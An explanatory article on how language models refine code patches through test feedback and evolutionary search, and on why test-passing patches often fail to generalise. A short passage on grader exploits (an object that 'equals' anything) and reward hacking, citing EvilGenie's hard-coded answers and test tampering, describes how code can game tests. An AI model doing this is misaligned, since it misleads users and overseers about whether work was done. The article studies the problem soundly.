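# Iterative and evolutionary refinement of code patches by language models, and whether the patches generalise

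## Patches, tests and what it means for a fix to generalise

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read a program and propose a change to it. In iterative refinement, other software runs the changed program and reports how it did, and the model uses that report to try again, repeating the process many times if needed. The evolutionary version keeps several changed programs at once, discards the ones that score badly, and has the model write new ones based on the rest. Independent sampling is a simpler alternative to both, in which the model makes many attempts from the same prompt without drawing on earlier ones, and only the best attempt counts.

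Each of these methods scores changes, almost always by running the program on a limited set of cases. A change can do well on those cases and badly on others. Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem years before language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

### Patches and tests

A patch is a set of edits to an existing program, meant to fix a bug, add a feature or improve a score. It can range from one deleted line to changes across a dozen files. Refinement means producing a new patch from an earlier one and information about how that patch performed.

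A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It passes if the two match and fails otherwise. Developers collect a project's tests in a test suite and run the suite after each change.

When judging a patch, it matters what part each test played in finding it. Visible tests are those whose results the search uses, even if the model never reads the test code. For example, a search that learns only that five out of seven tests passed is still guided by all seven. Held-out tests are not used to produce or select the patch, only to judge the final one. Regression tests check that behaviour that already worked still works. They are visible if the search runs them and held out if it doesn't.

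People who report bugs seldom supply tests for them, so a model writing a patch may have no test that checks the requested behaviour. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, reproduces this situation by hiding the tests that came with the developers' own fix. Several repair systems therefore have a model write tests from the problem description and use those instead, as Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. However, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a generated test may be based on the same misreading of the report that led to a bad patch, in which case the bad patch passes.

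A patch is plausible if it passes all the visible tests, and correct if it makes the program do what its developers intend on every input the program is supposed to handle. No practical test suite can establish correctness, so researchers use approximate checks. For *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026), two authors compared every plausible patch with the developer's fix and counted it as correct only if they agreed, after discussing any disagreements, that the two were equivalent.

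Test overfitting is passing the visible tests while failing held-out tests of the same intended behaviour. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and do worse on new data. No training takes place in the case of patches, though. What is too narrow is the code. The overfitting rate is a fraction:

overfitting rate = plausible patches that fail a held-out or regression test ÷ all plausible patches

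Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Ahmed and colleagues produced 229 patches that passed the generated tests, and 50 of those failed the hidden tests. That is 21.8% of the plausible patches but about 11% of the benchmark's 449 tasks, so one study's rate per plausible patch can't be compared directly with another's rate per task.

### An invented example

For example, a programmer writing a function that returns the number of days in February might remember that every fourth year is a leap year but forget the exception for century years.

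```python
def february_days(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:      # 4 divides the year exactly
        return 29
    return 28
```

In the modern calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not.

Suppose three visible tests check that the function returns 28 for 1900, 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. The buggy version fails only the test for 1900. One patch adds a line at the top that returns 28 if the year is 1900. Another implements the full leap-year rule. Both pass all three tests, so both are plausible, and a search that uses only those results cannot distinguish between them. A fourth test, which the search never ran, checks that the function returns 28 for 2100. The full rule passes it, but the patch that special-cases 1900 returns 29.

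A wrong patch can still pass a single held-out test. A programmer who half remembers the rule might write a patch that treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. That patch passes the visible tests and the held-out test for 2100. But it returns 28 for the year 2000, which the original function got right, and catching this error requires a regression test.

| Version | 1900 | 2023 | 2024 | 2100 (held out) | 2000 (regression) |
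|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Special case for 1900 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| No century is a leap year | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Full rule | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns an object that "equals" anything | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The last row shows a different kind of failure, a grader exploit, in which code scores well through a flaw in the grader without doing the task. The grader is whatever assigns the score that drives the search, such as a test suite, a simulator, a timer, or a reward model (a model trained to rate outputs). Here it checks whether the function's result equals 28 or 29. Python lets a programmer define what "equals" means for a new kind of object, so a patch can return an object that counts as equal to everything. Every test then passes, even though the function no longer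 computes a number of days.

The special case for 1900 is a fix, though far too narrow, because it gives the right answer for that year, whereas the exploit never gives a usable answer. Held-out tests expose the narrow fix but miss this exploit because they make the same faulty comparison as the visible tests. Counting the exploit as a plausible patch also lowers the overfitting rate. Two of the four plausible patches in the table overfit, a rate of 50%, but without the exploit the rate is two in three.

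The border between overfitting and exploiting the grader can be unclear. A patch could drop the calculation, look up the three visible years in a list and return 28 for everything else. It would be right about most years, so it could be called a very narrow fix or no fix at all. One way to decide would be to repair the grader without adding new inputs and see which patches still pass. By that standard, the object that equals anything is an exploit and the lookup list is overfitting, although most people who read the list would call it cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead counts hard-coded answers as reward hacking, the usual machine-learning term for gaming a score, along with most tampering with the test files. It leaves a grey area for heuristic solutions, such as code that solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones.

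In unclear cases, held-out tests did not settle whether a solution was general. Three times, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a heuristic that was not a general solution, while a few genuine attempts at a general solution failed a single held-out test because they were slow or missed an edge case. Language models still write narrow patches. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) lists "test-specific heuristic overfitting" among the ways they fail at repair, where the model writes a small rule to fit the observed failure and the patch passes every test the developers wrote.

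### Generalising to what?

A bug fix is usually said to generalise if it passes further tests of the same behaviour, as with the year 2100. The distinction between visible and held-out tests has become more useful as models have improved, because visible tests alone no longer separate good work from bad. In *SpecBench* (2026), which measures coding agents on long tasks, strong and weak models alike came close to full marks on the visible tests. The weaker models scored much lower than the stronger ones on the held-out tests, and even the strongest models did somewhat worse on these than on the visible tests.

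Sometimes the aim is a better algorithm, such as a routine that packs boxes into fewer lorries. There may be no known right answer to compare with, only a score to improve. The search scores each candidate on a sample of packing problems, and the candidate generalises to the extent that its advantage carries over to new inputs, such as more boxes, other shapes or orders from another warehouse. A routine that saves 5% on the sample might save 1% elsewhere, or do worse than the old routine. An overfitting rate does not capture these differences because it needs a pass or a fail for each patch, so it is more natural to compare scores on the old and new inputs.

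Patches can also be judged by maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. A maintainer wants the intended fix, but tests check only part of what was intended. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a patch offered to a project), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as an upper limit on what they can do.

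Many studies use the developer's historical fix to represent the maintainer's intention, but this can be too strict. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a bug in OpenLDAP, a directory server, that let an attacker take the service down. Their tool removed a faulty loop that handled very large request tags, and this limited tags to values up to 127. The developers had instead repaired the loop. Because OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, the two versions behave identically in practice. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, 45 of the 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct differed in their text from the developer's patch.

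### Repair before language models

The tool in the OpenLDAP story was GenProg, the best-known repair system of the years before language models. It used evolution in a fairly literal sense to search for patches. The user supplies a C program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that pass (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, *GenProg*, 2012). GenProg records which statements run during each test and concentrates its edits on those that run only when the program fails. An edit deletes a statement or inserts a copy of another statement from the same program, so GenProg never writes new code. The method relies on the assumption that a program missing a safety check in one place probably performs it correctly somewhere else.

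The baseline GenProg settings in *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair* (Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest, 2012) used a population of 40 candidate patches, each a list of edits. A patch's fitness was a weighted sum of the tests it passed, with extra weight on those that had exposed the bug. GenProg compared patches in random pairs and made the fitter of each pair a parent. Crossover mixed the edit lists of two parents, and mutation added a random edit. The search ran for at most 10 generations or 12 hours, and stopped early if a patch passed every test.

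GenProg defines a repair as a patch that makes the program pass its tests. The original GenProg work illustrates the risk in this definition with a web server that crashes on a malicious request. A version that ignores all requests does not crash either, so the suite also needs a test that fetches an ordinary page. This protection depends on how much the suite covers, and coverage varied enormously. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, used a benchmark with 8,471 tests for the programming language PHP and 12 for the compression program gzip, which ran to 491,000 lines. It reports repairs for 55 of the benchmark's 105 defects, which came from eight open-source programs, at an average of $7.32 in rented computing per success.

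Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Then they read the patches that passed, and for each wrong GenProg patch among them they produced a test that exposed it. They did much the same for two related systems, AE and RSRepair, the latter of which replaces evolution with random search.

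| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 105 (about 95%) were wrong, so passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct. The five correct patches covered 2 of the 105 defects. The 95% figure is not comparable with an overfitting rate measured on a fixed held-out suite, because Qi and colleagues could see the faulty patch when they wrote new tests, which makes for a stricter check.

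The other 304 GenProg patches passed their tests without producing the right outputs, because the grader was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, regardless of the image it produced. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched copy of PHP, so the patch could affect its own grading. If the patched copy crashed badly enough, the crash registered as a pass. Random edits were enough to find what amount to unintentional grader exploits.

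Most of the plausible patches only removed functionality. A typical defect was a check that fired when it should not. The suite tested for this false alarm but never tested that the check fired when it should, so a patch that deleted the check passed every test. In libtiff, this brought back an old security hole that let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

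Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, ran a controlled experiment instead of examining existing patches. They wanted to build patches with one test suite and judge them with another, but real projects rarely have two good, independent suites. So they collected 998 buggy versions of six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers, from a first-year programming course. The teacher had written one suite from the assignment text. The researchers made the other mostly by running KLEE, a tool that works out inputs to reach every branch of a program, on a model solution.

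GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) then tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the teacher's tests, with all or part of the teacher's suite visible and KLEE's suite held out. Each tool made 62,240 attempts, using 20 random starts per version at each of four suite sizes. GenProg found a plausible patch for 59.9% of the buggy programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. These percentages of tests passed are different from an overfitting rate, which is the percentage of patches that fail at least one held-out test.

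Both tools did the most damage to programs that already passed most of their tests, where they were more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it. For example, one student's median function passed six of the teacher's seven tests. When GenProg was given KLEE's six tests to repair it against, it produced a patch that passed all six but only five of the teacher's. Many of KLEE's inputs repeated a number, as in 0, 0, 1, so they barely tested how the function handled three different numbers. Across the dataset, patches built using KLEE's tests generalised much worse than patches built using the teacher's.

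Smith and colleagues tried two remedies for overfitting. Trimming GenProg's patches to the fewest necessary edits made no difference, and choosing each answer by a vote across several patches made very little. They also examined fixes by the students, who had worked under similar conditions: they saw from an automatic marker how many tests they passed, but never saw the tests. The students' fixes also overfitted, and the difference between them and the tools' patches was not statistically significant.

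The two studies seem to disagree about whether better test suites lead to better patches. Smith and colleagues found that suites with better coverage did. But when Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. They added tests for those and ran it once more, and it produced no patches. The most likely explanation is that a better suite can only choose among the patches a search is able to build. The code missing from a 20-line student program often appears elsewhere in the file, but in the large C programs it mostly did not. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Fitness scores also gave the search little guidance. Most defects had a single failing test, so the unrepaired program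 was already one test short of a perfect score, and there was no score in between to indicate partial progress.

A language model can read the bug report and write repairs using statements that appear nowhere else in the program. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 repair systems that use language models, released between January 2022 and April 2026. The method of proposing edits has changed almost completely since GenProg, but tests are still the standard way to guide a repair and to decide whether it worked.

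## Refining one patch from test feedback

The simplest form of refinement works on one patch at a time, much as a programmer would.

### The sequential loop

The loop begins with finding the faulty code. Many experiments skip this step by telling the model which lines to change, which makes the task considerably easier. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRACREPAIR*, measured the difference using GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on the 391 bugs of Defects4J 1.2, a benchmark of real bugs in Java projects. Their system correctly fixed 139 bugs when given the faulty lines and 105 without them. A model that isn't given the lines has to search for them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, gave the model tools to list directories, search for text and read up to 200 lines of a file at a time.

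The model drafts a patch from a prompt that usually contains the faulty function, the failing test and its error message. Other software applies the patch, compiles the program if necessary and runs the tests under a time limit, since a badly patched program may never finish. It then sends the outcome to the model as a message, and the model writes a new patch. Some systems send only the latest failure, while others also include every earlier attempt.

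The loop stops when a patch passes all the visible tests or the budget runs out, often after three to ten rounds. Yang and colleagues call a repair system procedural if its designers set the order of the steps, and agentic if the model decides what to do next. An agentic system may also let the model decide when to stop, and models differ in how well they judge this. In TDD-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 often kept working after its code had passed the current tests, whereas Qwen3-Coder-30B sometimes stopped while its code was still failing.

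### ChatRepair

*Keep the Conversation Going* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) describes ChatRepair, an early version of this loop built around ChatGPT. Xia and Zhang objected to independent sampling because a model that isn't given its earlier patches may write the same wrong one many times, and each copy costs money to generate and test.

ChatRepair fixes a bug through a single conversation with a language model. The opening message contains the buggy function, the name of the failing test, the line of the test that failed and the error message. If the patch fails, ChatRepair adds the new failure to the conversation and prompts the model again, until a patch passes every test or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

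The error message sometimes contains most of the information a model needs to fix the bug. In one case, a program that prints JavaScript code wrote the null character as `\0` where the test expected `\000`. A model would be unlikely to guess `\000` from the function alone, but it appears in the failing test.

After ChatRepair finds a plausible patch, it shows that patch to the model and asks for alternatives that also pass the tests, because even a wrong plausible patch often changes the right part of the program. Having several plausible patches makes it more likely that one is correct, but a developer still has to identify it. ChatRepair produced correct patches for 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs, at an average cost of $0.42 per fixed bug.

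### What the feedback contains

The leap-year function that wrongly returns 29 for 1900 can illustrate the main kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the model would receive |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail flag | One of the three tests failed. |
| Failing case | For 1900, the function returned 29, but the test expected 28. |
| Trace | With `year` at 1900, `year % 4 == 0` was true, so the function ran `return 29`. |
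| Diagnosis | The condition treats every century year as a leap year. Add the rule for years divisible by 100 and 400. |

If the feedback is only a pass/fail flag, the model has to guess which input failed. A failing test case gives it a specific target, but also enough information to write a special case for that input, such as 1900. A trace records which lines ran and what values the variables held. A diagnosis is an interpretation of that evidence and can be wrong.

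Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 up to ten attempts at each of 32 hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. After a wrong answer, the model received the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. After a timeout, it was told only that its code was too slow and needed a faster algorithm. The next attempt passed more tests after 34% of the wrong answers but only 20% of the timeouts. The less detailed feedback may explain part of that gap, but timeouts are probably also harder to fix because they often call for a different algorithm. Given the same information, the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved after 56% of their wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other two.

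*DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a trace can add with a Java function that turns a number into a shade of grey. The function limits the number to an allowed range, but then mistakenly computes the shade from the original number. Given −0.5, it crashes with an invalid-colour error. A model that sees only this error is likely to force the shade into the valid range. Print statements show that the limited number was 0.0 but the shade was −127, which suggests that the calculation uses the wrong variable. The paper counts the patch that forces the shade into range as incorrect because it masks the symptom. However, the calculation only rescales the number, so limiting the shade to 0–255 would return the same grey as the cleaner fix that the trace leads to.

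Experiments that remove the traces provide better evidence. Cheng and colleagues' system, again using GPT-3.5, correctly fixed 139 bugs with traces and 120 without them. Models from 2026 also benefit from seeing how a program ran, at least when the goal is speed. In *EFFIPAIR*, Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) had four such models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, revise Python programs to run faster. Adding a profile, which records where a program spends its time, raised the models' efficiency scores by about 2 to 5 points on a scale where 100 matches an expert's solution.

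Some systems diagnose the failure before asking for a revision. SAFEdit (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026), a system for editing code on instruction, uses fixed rules to turn a test log into a short report. The report includes the failed test, the type of error, the expected and actual values, and a suggested action. One such suggestion, "Modify the logic to match the expected calculation", adds little to the two values. PracRepair instead has the model ask up to ten questions about what happened, why it happened and how to change the code, and look up evidence for each answer. Adding these questions to a basic refinement loop raised the number of correct fixes from 105 to 115, even without the traces and other program context that the full system provides.

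Feedback from faulty tests can be worse than no feedback. TDD-Agent has the model write tests before it writes the code. When Yu and colleagues froze those tests after the first draft, GPT-5 mini completed 70.1% of functions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 79.6%, as judged by hidden tests. Both models did slightly better, at 72.1% and 81.5%, when they reviewed and revised their code without running any tests, and best, at 78.2% and 90.8%, when they could correct the tests as well as the code. Qwen3-Coder-30B did better with frozen tests than with no tests, but it also did best when it could correct them.

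### Going in circles and losing ground

A model can revise a program many times without changing the approach that makes it fail. Zhang and Kothari describe DeepSeek-R1's ten attempts at the LeetCode problem "Longest Special Path II". All ten exceeded the time limit. The fifth attempt passed 99.85% of the tests, and the other nine passed 99.56%.

The first program's running time could grow with the square of the size of the problem's tree, because at each node it might loop over a long stretch of the path to undo earlier changes. By the sixth attempt, the program looped over a stored list instead, but that list could be just as long. The program needed a different algorithm, but its pass rate made it look almost finished. After each attempt, the model received the same general advice to make its code faster.

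Further attempts can also undo progress, as the small gain from the fifth attempt had disappeared by the sixth. Sometimes a revision fixes one failure and causes another. This happened when PracRepair was used on a Java compression library that wrote out a buffer after seven bits instead of eight. The first patch corrected the condition inside the loop and removed the original error, but it caused a new one because the code after the loop still relied on the old condition. PracRepair then compared traces from before and after the patch, which led the model to the remaining fault.

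Revision can also break programs that already work. Hajizadeh and Jana tested several methods for speeding up code, including ECCO, a 2024 method that can revise a program using test results and a written critique. With GPT-4o mini, also from 2024, ECCO produced correct programs for 82% of tasks when generating them directly, but for only 51% when it used critique and test results. With DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, the drop was smaller, from 82% to 75%.

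One remedy is to keep the best version found so far. EffiPair, Hajizadeh and Jana's system, keeps all its candidates and bases each revision on the fastest correct one. They tested it with and without this retention on EvalPerf, a benchmark of performance-demanding tasks. With retention, the programs became faster and the share of correct ones held steady or rose. Without it, a slower or incorrect revision could replace a good one. The system checked correctness on about four inputs per task during refinement, while the final evaluation used 285, so the result does not depend only on the inputs that guided the search.

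EffiPair's gains were much smaller on real repositories. Refinement without retention made the code 0.76% faster on average, while keeping the best initial draft without refining it made the code 1.21% faster. This comparison is slightly uneven because the refinement figure covers 120 tasks rather than 125. Refinement with retention and profile feedback made the code 1.19% faster, so retention prevented the shortfall, but profile-guided refinement added nothing further.

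If a system can always return to an earlier version, its best score cannot fall, but this does not help the model find a new approach. Going back to the fifth LeetCode program would have kept a small gain and left the slow algorithm in place.

### REx: choosing which patch to revise

*Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents REx, which is designed to spread its attempts across both high-scoring and lower-scoring patches. A patch that passes six tests out of ten may be a single edit away from a full solution, while one that passes nine may be a dead end. Always revising the highest-scoring patch would therefore miss some patches that are easy to fix.

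REx treats the choice of which patch to revise next as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide their plays between the slot machine that seems best and others they have hardly tried. Each patch is a machine, or "arm", and pulling it means asking the model to revise that patch once. The pull succeeds if the new patch passes all the visible tests. Otherwise, the new patch becomes another arm.

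REx uses a probability distribution to represent its uncertainty about each patch's chance of leading to a full solution on the next revision:

chance of success ~ Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)

Here h is the share of visible tests the patch passes, and N is the number of times the model has revised it without reaching a full solution. The constant C sets the weight given to the pass rate. A Beta(a, b) distribution covers the values from 0 to 1, has a mean of a/(a + b), and becomes narrower as a and b grow. A patch with a higher pass rate therefore starts with a higher estimated chance of leading to a full solution, and each failed revision lowers that estimate.

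REx uses Thompson sampling to choose a patch. It draws one random number from each patch's distribution and revises the patch with the highest draw. The invented example below uses C = 5, the value in *PCBSchemaGen* (2026), which adapts REx to circuit-board design.

| Patch | Tests passed | Failed revisions | Distribution | Mean | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 of 10 | 4 | Beta(5.5, 5.5) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
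| Q | 6 of 10 | 0 | Beta(4, 3) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| R | 2 of 10 | 0 | Beta(2, 5) | 0.29 | 0.35 |

For P, the first number is 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5 and the second is 1 + 5 × 0.1 + 4 = 5.5. Before its four failed revisions, P had a mean of 0.79 and was by far the most likely to be chosen. Now Q has the highest draw, so the model revises Q. With different draws, it could have revised P, or occasionally R.

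Suppose the new patch, S, passes eight tests. Because S is not a full solution, the attempt counts as a failure for Q, whose distribution becomes Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 0.50. S joins the candidate patches with Beta(5, 2), which has a mean of 0.71. The progress from six tests to eight still counts because the pass rate of S is used to set its starting distribution.

REx counts failures against individual patches, which limits how well it can escape a bad idea. With C = 5, the first LeetCode program, which had a pass rate of 99.56%, would start with a mean of 0.85, and one failed revision would lower that to 0.75. But a revised program with the same slow algorithm and the same pass rate would also start at 0.85, because no failures would have been counted against it yet. CodeTriage, the system in *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), also uses the content of a proposed edit to decide whether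 to pursue it, which could in principle help it distinguish a new algorithm from a reworded old one.

### How quickly the gains fall off

Further rounds usually bring smaller gains, although few studies report results for each round. The last two columns of the table list what guided the revisions and how the result was evaluated.

| Study | Model | Success as the rounds go on | Guide | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
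| Tarshish and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 51.2% on the first try, 68.6% at the end | Benchmark's tests | The same tests |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 89 bugs with no revision, then 107, 119 and 139 | Project's tests | Developer's fix or human review |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 69.9% after round 1, 77.4% after 5, 78.2% after 10 | Model's own tests | Hidden project tests |
| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5%, 88.1%, 90.8% | Model's own tests | Hidden project tests |
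| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.5%, 58.5%, 59.3% | Model's own tests | Hidden project tests |

SAFEdit allows at most three refinement rounds. Its gain of 17.4 percentage points could include patches that overfit the tests, because the same tests were used both to refine and to evaluate them. Without separate figures for each round, it is unclear how much the later rounds contributed.

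The TDD-Agent results are more informative because the project's tests stayed hidden until the end. Rounds two to five added between 4 and 12 percentage points, depending on the model, and rounds six to ten added between 1 and 3. Scores were nearly flat from about the sixth or seventh round, partly because the models had already stopped work on many of the functions by then. The later rounds still cost money. For GPT-5 mini, going from five rounds to ten increased the average amount of text the model had to read by 29% and added less than one percentage point.

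PracRepair's gains did not shrink steadily. The third revision added 20 correct fixes, more than the second, and further revisions added none.

In the EffiPair study, two rounds of refinement still raised the 2026 models' efficiency scores by 5 to 9 points over the best initial draft. The final evaluation used 20 test cases per task, 16 of which had also guided program selection.

Zhang and Kothari used the same LeetCode tests to guide and grade every attempt. The two models without extended reasoning often stopped improving after one or two rounds. DeepSeek-R1 kept improving for longer, and its success rate levelled off after the eighth round in a small trial used to set the limit on rounds. In Python, it had solved none of the 32 problems on its first attempt, but in a calibration run it solved about 69% within ten attempts. However, Zhang and Kothari chose these problems because models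 often failed them on the first try, so fresh attempts without feedback would probably have solved some too.

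## Evolving a population of patches

REx spreads its attempts over many patches, but each revision starts from only one, so it never combines good ideas from different patches. An evolutionary method lets the model read several patches together and write a new one that draws on them all. GenProg's crossover had a similar purpose, but it could only exchange edits between two lists, without regard to what the edits did. *Integrating A Large Language Model Into Search-based Automated Program Repair* adds a language model to that older kind of search, and reports that the combination raised the share of fixable bugs by over 15 percentage points compared with either method alone.

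### A wrong idea that passes most tests

In *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair*, Le and Van (2026) use a textbook search problem to explain why a population might help. A rotated sorted array is a sorted list cut in two with the parts swapped, such as [4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2]. The function below, adapted from their example, should report whether such a list contains a target number. It checks the middle element, determines which half is in order, and uses that half's end values to decide which half to search next.

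```python
def contains(items, target):
    first, last = 0, len(items) - 1
    while first <= last:
        middle = (first + last) // 2
        if items[middle] == target:
            return True
        if items[first] <= items[middle]:    # treat the left half as sorted
            if items[first] <= target < items[middle]:
                last = middle - 1
            else:
                first = middle + 1
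        elif items[middle] < target <= items[last]:    # treat the right half as sorted
            first = middle + 1
        else:
            last = middle - 1
    return False
```

This works if no number appears twice. But in [1, 0, 1, 1, 1], the left, middle and right elements are all 1. The function treats the left half as sorted, rules it out, and searches the right half, so it never finds the 0.

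Le and Van give six tests, two of which use lists with repeated numbers. They describe both as failures, but the printed code finds the 3 in [1, 1, 1, 3, 1], so it passes five of the six. Le and Van found that REx and ChatRepair often adjusted comparisons in programs this close to a full score, which seem to need only a small correction. For example, replacing `<=` with `<` where the function compares the left and middle elements sends the search into the left half instead, so the function still misses the 0 and now misses the 3 too.

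No adjustment of this kind can work. The lists [1, 3, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 3, 1] both have a 1 at the left, middle and right, but the 3 is in the left half of the first list and the right half of the second. Any rule that picks a half from those three values and the target must fail on one of the lists. The correct fix drops an element from each end when all three values are equal, then repeats the comparison. A search that keeps revising its highest-scoring patch may never find this fix, because its best patches all require the function to determine which half is sorted.

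### How EvolRepair works

Le and Van's system, EvolRepair, starts by asking the model for six repairs of the faulty program and running each on all M tests. It records two things about every patch P:

fitness F(P) = number of tests P passes ÷ M

signature ψ(P) = the set of tests P passes

Two patches with the same fitness can have different signatures. EvolRepair measures how similar two signatures are by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tests both patches pass divided by the number that at least one of them passes:

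sim(P, Q) = |ψ(P) ∩ ψ(Q)| ÷ |ψ(P) ∪ ψ(Q)|

Here is an invented example with six tests.

| Patch | Tests passed | Fitness | Overlap with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.67 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| R | 1, 6 | 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

P and Q probably use much the same idea. R is a worse program, but it is the only one that passes test 6. In a larger population, EvolRepair would tend to put P and Q in one group and R in another. It forms groups by repeatedly merging those whose members overlap most on average, and by default it stops when two groups remain.

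It then forms two mixed groups by sampling from the original ones, so that patches like P and R can meet. A group contributes more members if it has a higher diversity score:

H(G) = −Σ sim(P, Q) × log sim(P, Q), summed over all pairs in the group

Two patches that pass exactly the same tests add nothing to this score, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Pairs that pass no tests in common also add nothing. Partial overlap adds the most, up to about 0.37 per pair.

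New patches come from recombination and mutation. In recombination, the model receives the problem and every patch in a group, compares the patches, and writes one new program that keeps the strongest logic and repairs the weak parts. Mutation is the refinement step from the previous section, in which the model revises one patch using a report of its failures. EvolRepair picks the patches to mutate at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness plus a small constant, so even a patch that fails every test can be picked.

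Finally, EvolRepair pools the old and new patches, removes duplicates, and keeps those with the highest pass rates, preferring shorter code in a tie. It does not use the signatures at this stage. R could therefore be among the first patches discarded, even though it is the only one that passes test 6, unless recombination had already put its idea into a better program. The process repeats for up to five rounds and stops early if a patch passes every test.

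### What EvolRepair's results measure

To build a set of bugs that models were unlikely to have seen in training, Le and Van had two Claude 3.5 models from 2024 write six solutions to each of 400 programming problems. They kept the programs that passed some tests but not all, which left 326 buggy programs from 120 problems.

EvolRepair makes at most 41 attempts per program, with six at the start and seven (four recombinations and three mutations) in each of five rounds. Le and Van gave REx and ChatRepair the same limit and ran each method five times. The table gives the average percentage of programs repaired in a single run. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the other two models date from the second half of 2025.

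| Method | Llama 3.3 | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 30.98% | 73.01% | 82.52% |
| ChatRepair | 34.36% | 85.92% | 93.25% |
| REx | 38.34% | 90.26% | 94.48% |
| EvolRepair | 43.25% | 92.94% | 96.63% |

EvolRepair's advantage over REx shrinks from 4.9 percentage points with the weakest model to 2.2 with the strongest, or about seven programs out of 326. DeepSeek V3.1 left few programs unrepaired under any method, so there was less room for improvement. For the same number of attempts with DeepSeek, EvolRepair cost 1.1 cents per program, compared with 0.98 for REx and 0.61 for ChatRepair.

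Mutation seems to have contributed more than recombination. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 96.63% to 88.11% without mutation, and to 94.50% without recombination, about level with REx. These figures may overstate the value of both operators, since removing one could also have removed its share of the 41 attempts. The choice of groups also mattered, as random groups gave 93.67%, slightly worse than no recombination. But grouping by fitness gave 96.03%, so grouping by signature succeeded on only about two more programs.

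Le and Van also checked whether good behaviour was scattered across different patches, as their argument requires. With Llama 3.3, the best patch from a REx run passed 74.4% of the tests on average, while the run's patches together passed 77.7%. For EvolRepair, the figures were 78.3% and 80.1%. Some useful behaviour was therefore scattered, and EvolRepair's best patch included more of it. But the gap was small for both methods, which suggests that most of the missing behaviour was in none of the patches.

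A repair counted as correct in this experiment if it passed the whole test suite, which had also supplied the fitness scores, signatures and failure reports. The percentages are therefore rates of plausible patches. They measure how well each method finds programs that pass a given suite, but do not show whether those programs generalise.

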